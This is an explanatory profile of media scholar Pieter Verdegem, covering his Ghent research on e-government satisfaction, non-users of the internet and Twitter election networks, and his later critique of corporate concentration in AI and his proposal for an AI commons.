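# Pieter Verdegem: career and work from Ghent University to the University of Westminster

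## Who is Pieter Verdegem, and where has he worked?

Pieter Verdegem is a media and communication scholar who earned his doctorate in Belgium and now works in London. He is Reader in Technology and Society at the University of Westminster and a member of its Communication and Media Research Institute (CAMRI). In Britain, a Reader ranks between a senior lecturer and a full professor. According to his Westminster staff profile, *Dr Pieter Verdegem*, he studies the political economy of media and digital technologies, and how AI and data affect society.

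Media scholars use "political economy" to mean the study of the power relations behind communication. Critical political economists focus on who owns and controls media and technology, and on unequal power. For example, they might ask who owns a search engine, how the owner makes money from it, what the owner collects from users, and whether those users have any say.

Verdegem now asks such questions about AI, and readers who follow debates about AI probably know him from *Dismantling AI capitalism*, an article in a 2024 issue of the journal *AI & Society*. "AI capitalism", a term he takes from earlier writers, is an economy in which a few companies control the data, staff and computing power that AI needs. He proposes the commons as an alternative: resources that a community holds and governs jointly. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*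 (2025) cites the article alongside work on "data labor" (producing the data that companies use), the decline of the data commons that AI developers draw on, and "open" AI systems that are in fact closed.

He began somewhere quite different, with governments that were trying to put their services, and their citizens, online.

### Ghent: the doctorate and MICT

Verdegem holds a master's degree in communication sciences and e-communication studies. "Communication sciences" is the usual Belgian name for what British universities call media and communication studies. He was a member of Ghent University's Department of Communication Sciences from 1 July 2004 to 31 August 2016, according to his entry on researchportal.be, a register of researchers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. For part of that time, he also held a post in Sweden.

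He obtained his PhD from Ghent in 2009. The PhD was on government strategies in the information society, particularly e-government and e-inclusion, according to his author's note to *Social Media for Digital and Social Inclusion* (Verdegem, 2011).

ICT, which appears throughout his early work, stands for information and communication technologies, such as computers, the internet and mobile phones. An "information society" is, loosely, one that depends on them, but Verdegem keeps the term for the social and cultural effects of the change and prefers "knowledge economy" for its technical and economic side. He admits that the division may look artificial.

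E-government means public services and contact with government that are available online, such as filing a tax return on a website instead of posting a form. Governments are drawn to it because information and communication technologies could make services better and more efficient, but they save nothing if nobody uses the services. Verdegem worked on this problem at Ghent. *User-Centered E-Government in Practice* sets out a model for measuring users' satisfaction, because satisfaction may determine whether people adopt such services in large numbers.

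E-inclusion, or digital inclusion, is policy that aims to let everyone take part in a society that depends on ICT, for example through free computer lessons for job-seekers in a public library. In *Information Society Policies 2.0* (2010), Verdegem called it "basically social inclusion in the knowledge society". He follows the European Commission in giving it two aims. The first is defensive, to stop disadvantaged groups from falling behind as everyone else moves online. The second is to use the new technology to improve the position of people who were already disadvantaged. The library lessons could serve both. He adds that, besides a connection and the ability to use a computer, people need to know what is on offer, to want it, and to have social ties that help them.

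E-inclusion policy addresses digital inequality, meaning differences between people in access to ICT, in skills, in use and in the benefit they get. Two neighbours may own the same phone and pay for the same connection, but one finds and completes a benefit claim on it while the other only makes calls. Counting phones would miss that difference. Verdegem grants that the older and better-known phrase, "the digital divide", helped get politicians to notice the issue, but he thinks its picture of haves and have-nots is too crude for analysis.

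Governments already had strategies on these matters when he wrote his thesis, and by 2009 those at the European level alone went back nearly a decade. The European Commission's eEurope programme, which dates from 2000, had the slogan "an information society for all". Its first action plan, which ran to 2002, called for cheaper, faster and safer internet access, investment in people's skills, and measures to get more people to use the internet. The next plan, to 2005, focused relatively less on inclusion and more on online services in government, education, health and business. Another strategy followed in 2005, with an inclusive information society among its three goals.

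By 2010 Verdegem was a senior researcher in Ghent's Research Group for Media and ICT (MICT), which began in 2004, the year he entered the department. The group does both basic social science and policy research on new media and ICT, according to *Research groups*, a directory of Ghent's media researchers on a website of the International Association for Media and Communication Research. MICT now stands for Media, Innovation and Communication Technologies. The group mainly studies how people interact with technology, how they experience it and how it affects them. It also helps to design user interfaces, according to imec's *MICT*.

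MICT was part of both Ghent University and the Interdisciplinary Institute for Broadband Technology (IBBT), a non-profit research institute that the Flemish government founded. IBBT brought companies, public authorities and non-profit organisations together in joint ICT projects. It later changed its name to iMinds, and in September 2016 it merged with imec, an international research and development centre, so MICT is now a joint group of imec and Ghent University.

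### Uppsala, 2011–2012

From 2011 to 2012, Verdegem was a postdoctoral research fellow in the Department of Informatics and Media at Uppsala University in Sweden. He kept his ties with Belgium during this time, and listed both Uppsala and MICT as his affiliations in the 2011 article.

Uppsala University's Department of Informatics and Media belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences, but its roughly 70 staff include people who study information systems and the design of interactive technology as well as media and communication, according to the university's *About Department of Informatics and Media*. Uppsala has taught media and communication for well over fifty years. The subject has been part of this department only since the early 2010s, according to the university's *Research in Media and Communication Studies*, so the arrangement was still new or nearly new when Verdegem worked there.

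One of the department's professors at the time was Christian Fuchs, an Austrian social theorist who trained in computer science and became a prominent critic of commercial social media. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Fuchs was at Uppsala from October 2010 to January 2013, a period that includes all of Verdegem's fellowship. They also had professional contact outside the department. In the summer of 2010, while still at Ghent, Verdegem presented a paper near Barcelona at the third meeting of the ICTs and Society Network, an international group of scholars that Fuchs co-founded. Verdegem extended the paper into his 2011 article in *tripleC*, an open-access journal that Fuchs edits, and in it he thanked Fuchs and an anonymous reviewer for their reviews. Verdegem and Fuchs later wrote a paper together.

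In May 2012 the department hosted the network's next conference, on critical theories of social media, a very different subject from satisfaction with government websites. Fuchs (2012), in *The 4th ICTs and Society Conference*, counted 170 participants and fifteen keynote talks. Graham Murdock of Loughborough University distinguished three kinds of media economy, based on commodities (things people buy and sell), public goods and gifts. Wolfgang Hofkirchner, from Vienna, spoke of a conflict between the enclosure of the commons and movements to reclaim them. Fuchs argued for an alternative internet, which he thought could come about only through struggles to strengthen the commons.

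### Ghent again, 2012–2016

Verdegem then became Assistant Professor in New Media and ICT at Ghent. He appears with the title "Prof. dr." on the examining committee of *De studie van interactiviteit in een Web 2.0-context* (Mechant, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the academic year 2011–2012 on interactivity on YouTube, Flickr and deviantART. Professor Lieven De Marez, whom IAMCR now lists as MICT's contact, supervised the thesis.

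By this time, much of his research was about social media. Researchportal.be lists two projects under his name from these years. One, in 2014 and 2015, was on Twitter's influence on where journalists find their sources. The other, a doctoral project on social media in election debates, ran from January 2013 until October 2017, more than a year after he had left the department.

### Westminster and CAMRI

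Verdegem moved from Ghent to the University of Westminster, where he was Senior Lecturer in Media Theory before his promotion to Reader in Technology and Society. The earlier title appears in an older profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, and in the author's note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *AI for Everyone?*, a book he edited.

Verdegem belongs to CAMRI, Westminster's institute for research on media and communication, where political economy is well established. Peter Goodwin, a research fellow of the institute who has worked at the university since 1994, specialises in the political economy of media, media policy and the television industry. Fuchs came to Westminster from Uppsala in 2013 and directed CAMRI from 2015 to 2022. He taught a module on the political economy of communication every academic year from 2013/14 to 2021/22.

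CAMRI's first policy brief, which Fuchs wrote in 2018, is a good example of this tradition. It was about a tax on online advertising, a market that Google and Facebook dominated. Companies like these used international financial structures to avoid paying tax. In a book published the same year, Fuchs presented the tax as the foundation for a "public service internet", analogous to public service broadcasting. He looked beyond the lost revenue to ask what kind of internet the money could pay for and who should run it.

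From February 2012 to January 2015, CAMRI and the Uppsala department were partners in two EU-funded research projects on surveillance. The first, PACT, collected evidence on how European citizens judge surveillance technologies in real life and whether they see a tension between security and privacy. The second, RESPECT, covered tools such as closed-circuit television, database mining and the tracking of people's locations and payments. Its researchers asked whether the use of these tools was "in balance" and, where it was not, what technical or practical changes might help.

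Verdegem leads one of CAMRI's research themes, Communication, Technology and Society, and is course leader of Westminster's master's degree in AI, Data and Communication. According to his University of Westminster profile, he invites doctoral proposals on AI, data and society; the economics and politics of digital platforms; or the automation and datafication of communication. Datafication means converting everyday activity into data, as when a music service logs each song a listener skips.

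Fuchs stayed at Westminster until 2022, when he left for Paderborn University in Germany. He and Verdegem were therefore colleagues twice, in two countries, and the second time Fuchs directed the institute to which Verdegem belonged. These overlaps are not evidence that Fuchs played a part in either of Verdegem's appointments.

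## What did he study at Ghent?

Most of Verdegem's research at Ghent was about users. He studied whether people were satisfied with online government services, why some people did not go online and, later, who talked to whom on Twitter during elections. He did nearly all of this research with colleagues, and much of it used surveys and statistics.

### Online public services

In the 2000s, European governments tended to judge their progress in e-government by how many public services were online and how sophisticated those services were. Consultancy firms such as Accenture and Capgemini ran benchmarks of 20 basic services. Researchers call this supply-side benchmarking, because it measures what a government supplies. In *Measuring for Knowledge*, Verdegem, Stragier and Verleye (2010) accept that such figures are useful but object that they leave out the user. Services were becoming more sophisticated,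 but in most Western countries their use had stopped growing.

Counting the services a government has put online can show that it is busy, and perhaps that it is saving money, but not that anybody is better off. A town that puts all 20 services online scores 20 out of 20, even if a resident who needs a birth certificate cannot find the right page, fails twice to log in and drives to the town hall. It would get the same score if she had finished online in five minutes.

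Verdegem was working on an alternative by 2007, when he and a colleague published an early framework for measuring satisfaction, Verdegem and Hauttekeete (2007), in *User Centered E-Government*. He published the full model with Gino Verleye, also of Ghent, in 2009. They began with theories of ICT acceptance, which try to explain why people take up a new technology or leave it alone, and derived from them a conceptual model of what makes a user satisfied. They then used both qualitative and quantitative research to turn the model into indicators, meaning specific things that a questionnaire can ask about. An indicator of this kind might be how easily a visitor found the right form. Finally, they tested the indicators on data from five Flemish government websites and shortened the list. It went from 29 indicators to nine that still covered the whole conceptual model, according to Stragier,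 Verdegem and Verleye (2010), in *How is e-Government Progressing?*

The method for combining the indicators was structural equation modelling. Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so the method treats it as a hidden ("latent") variable and each answer as an imperfect sign of it:

answer = loading × satisfaction + error

When the variables are on a standard scale, the loading normally lies between −1 and 1, and its square is the share of the variation in the answers that satisfaction accounts for. An item with a loading of 0.9 shares 81% of its variation with satisfaction, and an item with a loading of 0.5 shares only 25%. Researchers can therefore shorten the list by keeping only the most informative items when several cover the same part of the model. The people who run a website can then ask visitors nine questions instead of 29.

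The more ambitious 2010 work with Jeroen Stragier and Verleye was part of a project to build an e-government monitor for the Belgian government. The team gathered about 830 indicators, grouped under some 160 key ones, in five domains: context (such as the price of the cheapest internet connection), input (money and staff), output (the services themselves), outcomes (including use and satisfaction), and impact on users, suppliers, the economy and society. That was far too many for a usable monitor, so the team tried two ways of choosing among them.

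One method was to ask experts. Five officials took part in a focus group, and five researchers gave individual interviews. Both groups wanted data on outcomes and impact, and neither considered input much of a priority. The other method was to analyse existing Belgian survey data statistically. Some of the data came from a panel of internet users and non-users, surveyed in three waves for Fedict, the federal agency for ICT, and some came from the national statistics department. Verdegem and colleagues describe a database of almost 10,000 respondents.

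In their worked example, respondents rated their satisfaction with the websites of their city, province, regional government and federal government on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers assumed that a single latent variable, satisfaction, underlies all four ratings. They also allowed the errors in the regional and federal ratings to correlate, because they hypothesized that citizens see both as part of one central government. The researchers concluded that the four ratings reliably measure satisfaction with government websites.

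That result is weaker than it sounds. The model has nine adjustable quantities to reproduce only ten numbers (the four ratings' variances and six covariances), so there is very little room for it to fail. The ratings could also be consistent for reasons other than the websites, since a person who generally trusts the government may give all four an 8.

The team also acknowledged that the questionnaire was designed for a different purpose and that many of its questions allowed only "yes" or "no", whereas the method works best with graded answers. The team had no data on impact, which the experts particularly wanted to know about. It advised settling the framework first and then writing a questionnaire to fit it.

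### People who stayed offline

Satisfaction scores are also limited because only users can give them. To understand non-users, Verdegem went back to the theories of acceptance.

The best known of these is the diffusion theory of Everett Rogers, an American scholar of communication. Rogers held that people judge an innovation by five things: its advantage over what they already have, its fit with their lives, its complexity, whether they can try it out and whether they can see its results. Later researchers added factors of their own, until nobody had a good overview. *Conditions for Technology Acceptance*, a 2008 conference paper by Verdegem and De Marez, presented a combined list of 19 factors. Ten concern the product, eight the person (such as optimism about technology or willingness to pay), and the last is marketing.

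The Ghent group had tried this list on two products that were about to go on sale in Belgium. In 2006, 269 people had two months to test a mobile news service. In 2007, a representative sample of 405 people in Flanders watched short films about mobile television. Both groups then responded to 47 statements, for example that the service seemed expensive. The answers accounted for 50% to 80% of the variation in intention to adopt among people likely to adopt early and the early majority after them, and 34% to 42% among later adopters. The factors that mattered also differed by product and group. Cost, for instance, was significant only for mobile television, and only among the very last group.

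These percentages probably overstate how much the list explains, since 47 statements will account for much of the variation among a few hundred people, split into segments, by chance alone. They also measure intentions to subscribe, not actual subscriptions. Still, the differences between products and groups gave the authors reason to doubt that one short list of causes would apply to everyone. They returned to the subject in *Rethinking determinants of ICT acceptance* (2011), an article in the journal *Technovation* that again sought an integrated overview.

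A government that wants everyone online has to reach late adopters, the customers who interest companies least. In 2006 the Belgian government worked with internet providers, computer makers and shops on a campaign called "Internet for all", which offered a computer, an internet connection and a training session for €750 to €1,000. By one calculation, it contributed 16% of the increase in new connections over a year, but the package was still too expensive for some people. Then a representative of a physiotherapists' professional organisation happened to call and suggested aiming the campaign at its members too. Physiotherapists were not an obvious group in need of help, and the call helped prompt a rethink.

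Verdegem and Verhoest (2009), in *Profiling the non-user*, argue that a general campaign suits the early days of the internet, when many people need only a small push. As more people go online, those who remain offline are more likely to lack money or skills, or to be hard to convince. Some face a mixture of these problems, while others face mainly one. Verdegem and Verhoest therefore want policy tailored to different groups.

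Three invented non-users show why. Maria, a single mother, works on a computer all day and would like one at home, but she cannot afford the monthly bill. Jozef, who is retired, has his son's old laptop and a connection but doesn't know how to begin. Karel is a physiotherapist who could easily pay and would learn quickly, but he keeps his appointments in a paper diary and sees no reason to change. A large enough subsidy would get Maria online, but it would not help Jozef, who needs patient lessons, or Karel, who needs to see something useful that he cannot do on paper.

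The 2008 paper also reports a survey of real non-users, which Fedict commissioned. It starts from what the researchers call "relative utility", the idea that each kind of person has a turning point at which the benefits of using a technology outweigh the drawbacks. That point depends on the person's access, skills and attitudes. Interviewers questioned 184 people from ten groups, including single mothers and physiotherapists. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found five profiles. Maria would probably be a "skilled ICT-lover with limited access", and Jozef one of "the willing but incapable". The others were "price sensitive pragmatists", "self-conscious indifferents" and "incapable refusers".

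People's social group was statistically related to their profile. This mattered for policy because a government can reach a group such as physiotherapists through their association, but cannot easily find everyone with a particular profile, such as the self-conscious indifferents. After the survey, the researchers used in-depth interviews and focus groups to learn what might get people past the turning point.

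The sample was small for this purpose, averaging about 18 people per group. The researchers chose the groups for their variety and did not claim that they represented the population, so the survey cannot show how many Belgian non-users fit each profile. The test shows that group and profile are related, but not how closely, and a policy aimed at whole groups depends on how close the relation is. If half of all single mothers without the internet resemble Maria and half resemble Jozef, a single offer to all of them will miss half.

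Ilse Mariën, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), later criticised typologies of this kind. *Who's in, who's out* (Mariën, 2016) lists Verdegem and Verhoest's work among five examples. She calls such attempts valuable but says they lack theory, use too few indicators, consider too little context and put too much emphasis on measuring how much people use technology. She criticises the five as a group, and some of her points fit Verdegem and Verhoest's work better than others. Relative utility is a theory, if a modest one, and a study of non-users can hardly overemphasise how much people use technology. The complaints about indicators and context are harder to answer, because the five profiles rest largely on access, skills and attitudes.

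Mariën also cites research that found that some people in poverty, and some young people outside work, education and training, are good with digital media although their peers are not. This is a problem for the Ghent approach, which assumes that people in similar social positions have similar access, skills and attitudes. Her own scheme uses five indicators of social exclusion, such as income and wellbeing, and eight of digital exclusion. It has eight profiles, including "Unexpected Digital Masters", who do better online than expected, and "Unexpected Digital Drop-Outs", who do worse.

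One of Mariën's indicators is the support people have around them, which she concludes helps determine whether they can use technology independently. The 2008 survey included questions on social influence, but they were drawn from statements about mobile services that mostly concern other people's opinions, such as whether friends would approve, rather than practical help, such as a niece coming round to fix the connection. By the time of Mariën's criticism, Verdegem had addressed this kind of help himself in *With a little help from my friends* (Courtois and Verdegem, 2016), an article about social support and digital inequality. Jozef might not need a course if he had a patient niece to help him. Without that help, he might finish the course and be stuck again a week later.

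In the 2024 Digital Inclusion Barometer, 5% of Belgians aged 16 to 74 still did not use digital technology and another 35% had limited skills, according to Orange Belgium's *The digital divide in Belgium*. Verhaert, Van Audenhove and colleagues (2024) studied six Belgian governments in a policy brief from the VUB and Ghent. All six invested in digital inclusion between 2020 and 2024, but they relied mainly on subsidies, and only two consciously coordinated their efforts across policy areas.

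### Twitter, elections and television

Around 2012, Verdegem began studying people who were very active online. He did most of this work with Evelien D'heer, whose doctoral thesis, *Social media logic meets political communication* (2016), he supervised at Ghent. According to researchportal.be, the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO) funded his project on journalists' sources, and Ghent's Special Research Fund (BOF) funded the one on election debates.

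The mass media had traditionally stood between citizens and political institutions. In *Tweeting the elections in Belgium*, Verdegem, D'heer and Mechant (2013) suggested that social media might change this, since anyone with an account could address a minister directly, though the minister might not respond.

*Conversations about the elections on Twitter* (D'heer and Verdegem, 2014), published in the *European Journal of Communication*, is the main study of the question. D'heer and Verdegem took their theory from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a set of "fields", such as politics or journalism, in which people compete for position. A field is autonomous to the extent that it runs on its own rules. The less autonomous Twitter was, the more a person's standing in politics or the media would carry over to it.

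Belgium held local elections on 14 October 2012. The researchers collected tweets with the hashtag #vk2012 from 1 September to 21 October, which gave them 43,447 messages from 11,658 users. They kept only the roughly 7,000 tweets (about 16%) in which one user replied to another or mentioned another by name. They labelled senders and receivers as politicians, media or citizens, and mapped who addressed whom in four periods: the campaign, its final week, election day and the week after.

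The resulting network was loose, with no single centre, and most of the people in it were citizens. But politicians and the media received significantly more replies and mentions, which made them more central. They were also closely connected to one another and had significantly fewer two-way exchanges than citizens did. So citizens could easily join the debate, but attention still went largely to people who were already prominent. D'heer and Verdegem read this as a sign that Twitter depended on the political and media fields.

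The result reflects conditions in Belgium in 2012, when about 27% of Dutch-speaking Belgians had a Twitter account, compared with 62% on Facebook. Only about 11% of mayors were on Twitter. The researchers suspected that many participants were political or news "junkies". Broadcasters had also promoted the hashtag on screen, so the mainstream media helped create the conversation in which they turned out to be central. Twitter has since become X, under a different owner, and the pattern may no longer hold.

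Searching by hashtag could also miss replies. If a voter asked a mayor a question with #vk2012 and the mayor answered without the tag, a researcher searching for #vk2012 would find only the question, and the mayor would appear to have ignored the voter. If established figures dropped the tag more often than citizens did, some of their apparent reluctance to reply would come from the sampling.

D'heer and Verdegem knew in 2014 that their method could miss follow-up messages, and they examined the problem with data from the next Belgian elections. *#MissingData* (D'heer, Verdegem and De Grove, 2016) combined tweets that carried the election hashtags during part of the May 2014 campaign with streams of tweets from individual users, to catch untagged replies. In 2017, a larger team that included computer scientists used untagged replies from the #vk2014 debate as a test. *What are we missing?*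 (D'heer, Vandersmissen and colleagues) compared these with tagged replies and examined how much including them affected the study of interactions between users. Because people who are already talking to each other have little need for a hashtag, a sample can contain every tagged tweet and still give a poor picture of a conversation.

During the 2012 campaign, D'heer and Verdegem also studied tweets about several episodes of *De Zevende Dag*, a Flemish current affairs programme that consisted mostly of political debate. They combined the tweets with what users told them, because tweets often don't show why viewers reacted and don't capture those who post nothing. In *@THEVIEWER* (2016), they turned to the newsroom and studied the online and offline effects of a "conversation manager" at a public broadcaster.

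## How did he come to criticise the ownership of AI, and what does he propose?

Before he criticised AI companies, Verdegem criticised European governments, in a 2011 article in *tripleC*, for putting economic goals ahead of social and cultural ones in their information society policy. Officials did write about inclusion, but he doubted that it fitted with the pursuit of growth as easily as they implied. He concluded that researchers should advise policymakers and hold them responsible for giving social and cultural goals equal attention, rather than stay neutral and only describe policy.

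The article also has an early version of his later argument about data. People who post on YouTube or Facebook help make the product, and the company sells their attention to advertisers. Following Fuchs, Verdegem called these users an "audience commodity". But he gave the point only a paragraph, and elsewhere he was hopeful that social media would let users, rather than technology, drive innovation. He wanted governments to have better priorities but did not yet call for different owners.

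### From Swedish policy to digital capitalism

Two years later, in *Towards a Participatory, Co-operative and Sustainable Information Society?*, Verdegem and Fuchs (2013) compared Swedish ICT policy documents from 1994 to 2011 with the Digital Agenda, the European Commission's 2010 strategy. They examined whether each text accepted or questioned neoliberalism (roughly, the view that free markets and strong property rights serve people best) and how it related economic growth to other goals. They called a vision "reductionist" if it made everything depend on technology or the economy, and "dualist" if it listed social and environmental goals beside growth without asking whether they conflict. They favoured a "dialectical" vision, which treats the goals as dependent on one another and addresses conflicts between them.

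They classed the Swedish plans of 1994 and 1998 as reductionist and those from 2000 onwards as dualist. They considered the Digital Agenda reductionist too, because even its section on digital skills presented these skills as something Europe needs for innovation and growth. They found no dialectical vision in either the Swedish plans or the Digital Agenda. Meanwhile, the share of Swedes at risk of poverty had risen from 8% in 1999 to 13.3% in 2009. They concluded that people produce the commons co-operatively and "hence should" own them collectively, and that a truly participatory information society could not be capitalist.

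A reader who does not already share Verdegem and Fuchs's view of neoliberalism has reason to be wary of this analysis. They looked for neoliberalism using questions that treated it as a fault, and the poverty figures don't show whether the policies caused what happened while they were in place. Their claim that the early Swedish plans ignored non-economic goals also looks strained, since they report that the commission behind the 1994 plan had the task of improving people's quality of life. Much of the theory comes from Fuchs's earlier work, so it is hard to tell how far Verdegem would have gone alone.

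He then turned from policy to companies. In *Digital capitalism*, Verdegem (2019) reviewed three books about work in the digital economy. Nick Dyer-Witheford wrote about the growing gap between precarious workers and wealthy elites, and Jack Linchuan Qiu compared conditions at Foxconn, which makes Apple's devices, with the slave trade. Trebor Scholz proposed a remedy, the "platform cooperative", in which workers, unions or cities would copy the technology of a company such as Uber and own the copy. Verdegem welcomed the idea but noticed that most of Scholz's ten principles were about working conditions. He wanted to know how a platform could also serve its unpaid users and society at large.

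He also raised an objection to cooperatives from the Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg, who argued in 1900 that their members have to act as their own capitalist employers because they still sell in a competitive market. Suppose forty drivers set up their own taxi app and a rival cuts its fares by a fifth. Even though they own the app, they still have to choose between cutting their own pay and losing passengers. Verdegem did not expect much help from governments either, and cited the theorists Bob Jessop and David Harvey, who hold that states tend to put business first. He suggested that the change might have to be more structural, and pointed to the commons.

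### The argument about AI

Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, applied these ideas to AI. The article appeared online in April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT.

He begins by classing AI as a "general purpose technology", the economists' term for technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. Such a technology is widely used, keeps improving and makes innovation possible in many sectors. It also produces winners and losers. Verdegem infers that society should consider treating AI as a public utility instead of leaving it to the market alone.

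The classification alone does not justify that conclusion. Steam engines also changed whole economies, but factory owners mostly just bought them. Electricity was a candidate for public control largely because one company's wires usually served a whole town. So the case depends on whether AI also tends towards monopoly, and Verdegem spends most of the article arguing that it does.

His first reason is how companies collect and use data. The owner of a free map app, for example, can record where people drive, use the records as raw material to train a system that predicts traffic, and make money from them through advertising. Verdegem calls this commodification because it turns a drive to work into something to trade. Following the scholar Jathan Sadowski, he calls it extraction when a company takes data without meaningful consent or fair compensation.

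The data then helps the company grow. Better traffic predictions attract more drivers, whose records improve the next version's predictions. A newcomer with a better-designed program but few users starts behind and may stay there. The strength of this loop depends on how much the extra data helps. If a thousand drivers have already shown that a road is jammed, for example, records from the next thousand add little. Verdegem does not estimate the size of this effect.

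Companies also compete for specialists, who are scarce because the training takes years. Large companies often buy start-ups mainly for their staff, and the famous example is Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind. Verdegem objects that this creates a divide between a few developers on enormous salaries and the badly paid people who do the hidden work behind AI.

Computing power may be the hardest thing for a newcomer to match. Training and running AI systems takes large data centres, which only companies with a great deal of capital can build. Everyone else, including would-be rivals, rents from these companies, which keep control of what happens on the machines. Verdegem cites research by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, who documented a "compute divide" separating large companies and elite universities from smaller companies and universities.

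To show the extent of the concentration, he gives the stock-market values of eight American and Chinese companies. For the five American ones, he also gives the number of AI companies each had bought since 2010, according to the research firm CB Insights.

| Company | Value in April 2010 ($bn) | April 2015 | April 2021 | AI acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 238 | 750 | 2,194 | 29 |
| Microsoft | 270 | 387 | 1,899 | 13 |
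| Amazon | 63 | 197 | 1,749 | 7 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 168 | 387 | 1,577 | 15 |
| Facebook (Meta) | – | 230 | 922 | 12 |
| Tencent | 37 | 198 | 764 | – |
| Alibaba | – | 212 | 626 | – |
| Baidu | 22 | 77 | 73 | – |

These figures are good evidence of the companies' wealth but poor evidence that they control AI. A share price reflects everything a company sells, including phones and advertising. Apple comes first in both value and acquisitions but is not a leading developer of AI models. Baidu has invested heavily in AI and was worth slightly less in 2021 than in 2015. The count of acquisitions is also crude, since it gives DeepMind the same weight as a start-up with five employees. The values do show which companies can afford data centres and salaries, and that matters more for Verdegem's argument.

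He expects companies in this position to turn to enclosure, a word that once meant fencing off common land. Here it means that a dominant company controls access to its data and makes it hard for users to leave. He gives the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that would share its research and which, he writes, corporate investors including Microsoft now dominate. The example is odd because OpenAI was not a monopolist in 2022, and the changes were to its openness and funding rather than to its users' freedom to switch.

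### OpenAI, Anthropic and open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the leading developers of AI, but neither is on Verdegem's list of eight. This seems to weaken his argument, because newcomers should not be able to overtake companies that hold all the data, staff and computing power.

But they had help from those companies. OpenAI had Microsoft's money and data centres, and Anthropic has taken investment from Amazon and Google and rented computing power from both, so his point about computing holds up fairly well. His argument about the data loop is weaker, because neither company started with a search engine or a social network, and their early language models learned largely from text that other people had put on the public web. A large user base therefore looks less necessary than he supposed, though the use of public text fits his complaint that companies turn shared resources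 into private products.

A developer can also depend on a large company's money without being controlled by that company. An investor may share in the profits without choosing what the developer builds, and a developer with two suppliers can use the competition between them to get better terms. Judging who controls AI would require knowing the terms of these deals, such as voting rights and what happens if a supplier withdraws.

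Open-weight models are another complication. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable machines can run and adapt the model. A hospital could keep using its copy even if the developer raised its prices or shut down, so this kind of enclosure would fail. However, the hospital would still need computing power, would usually not get the training data, and would have no say in the next version, which the developer could keep closed. Meta and Alibaba, both on Verdegem's list, have published weights. Open weights give users only access to a model, whereas in a commons they would also govern it.

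### Shared data, public computing and common ownership

He proposes a remedy for each thing he thinks the companies have concentrated. For data, he proposes a commons that citizens contribute to and use, with few or no intellectual property restrictions. One way to run it is through a data trust, a third party between the people who produce data and the organisations that want it, which permits only uses agreed in advance. For example, patients at several hospitals might place their X-rays in a trust, which could let a university and a small company use them to train software to spot fractures but refuse an insurer that wanted to use them to set premiums.

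He wants governments to pool money, nationally or internationally, to build computing capacity that researchers, companies and interest groups can use. For expertise, he wants more funding for universities, so that they can keep their researchers, and for public IT services, so that they outsource less.

He answers the claim that public investment stifles innovation with examples from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Government money backed GPS, touch screens and Siri, and the US National Science Foundation funded the work behind Google's search algorithm. These are good examples of public money producing innovation, but private companies ended up with the products, so public funding alone would not give Verdegem what he wants.

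He therefore adds common ownership and governance. Communities would own the technologies that produce AI, and representatives of different groups would help run them. Workers would have a say in which jobs to automate. He compares this with the regulators that already protect the public in postal services, electricity, broadcasting and telecommunications, although those regulators mostly oversee companies they do not own.

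Verdegem thinks breaking up the companies might be counter-productive, since a social media platform is useful because it connects everyone. If a court split Facebook into three networks, a user might find her sister on one and her choir on another. This is a reasonable worry about social networks, but it is much weaker for the rest of AI. Friends can use different chatbots and still stay in touch, and a court could separate a company's data centres from its AI laboratory without cutting off any user from another. Competition authorities can also block acquisitions, and it is surprising that Verdegem does not discuss this, given how much he emphasises purchases of start-ups.

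He also does not say how much the commons would cost or how the technologies would pass from their present owners to the public. His position on capitalism is more cautious than the one he and Fuchs took in 2013. He concludes that the commons and capitalism can coexist, whereas some writers expect the commons to replace capitalism. His plan still needs governments to pay for a great deal, though in 2019 he gave reasons to doubt that they would. He also recommends platform cooperatives as an inspiration but does not return to Luxemburg's objection.

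### The lesson of free software

A successful commons can still enrich the companies it was meant to restrain. Volunteers built much free and open-source software, which anyone may use and change, including the operating system GNU/Linux. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) support an AI commons, but they admit that the large technology companies built their businesses on such software while many of its contributors gained nothing directly. The same could happen with Verdegem's data commons if it has few restrictions, because the companies with the most computing power can benefit most from it.

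Kostakis and Tympas answer that openness is only one of four conditions. The others are public funding that reaches the people who maintain the tools, democratic control over how the tools are used, and social ownership of the infrastructure. They want governments that buy AI to favour projects that communities really govern over those that merely carry an "open-source" label.

Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in a small New Zealand town. It collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent, and trained its own model to help revive the Māori language. It also wrote a licence to stop anyone from using the data against the community. The licence deals with the free-software problem by giving up some openness and letting the community decide who may use what it has made.

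The example shows that a small organisation can build something useful for a particular purpose, but Te Hiku Media still had to buy its processors, at a 50% discount, and working with one language is a much smaller job than building a general assistant. Kostakis and Tympas think that small, specialised models can often replace giant ones. If they are right, a commons needs far less money than Verdegem's plan suggests, though the cost of computing remains an obstacle if people mostly want a general assistant.

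### Asking people about AI

Verdegem wants the public to have more say over AI, and in 2022 he and Andrea Medrado, a colleague at CAMRI, tried this on a small scale. *Participatory action research in critical data studies* (Medrado and Verdegem, 2024) draws on a Latin American tradition in which researchers and participants study a problem together in order to change it. Two of its main figures are the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda. Academics often take theories from richer countries and test them in poorer ones, and Medrado and Verdegem wanted to do the reverse.

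They ran four workshops in London with 20 people aged 20 to 43: sixteen students, two technology workers and two activists. The group began with stories about the unseen workers in poorer countries on whom AI depends. Each participant then documented a day with AI in writing, video or pictures. In later sessions the group discussed these pieces, listed problems and designed responses.

Medrado and Verdegem report that participants came to see autonomy as less individual and more political. One participant had tried to pay the deposit on a room and got stuck with a chatbot that could not help. Another was surprised when LinkedIn suggested a former girlfriend as a contact. At first the group mainly resented being told what to like. Then the same man said delivery systems did not accept his address in a remote Italian village, and an activist brought up predictive policing. Participants also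 grew suspicious of "empathy" as a word companies use for marketing.

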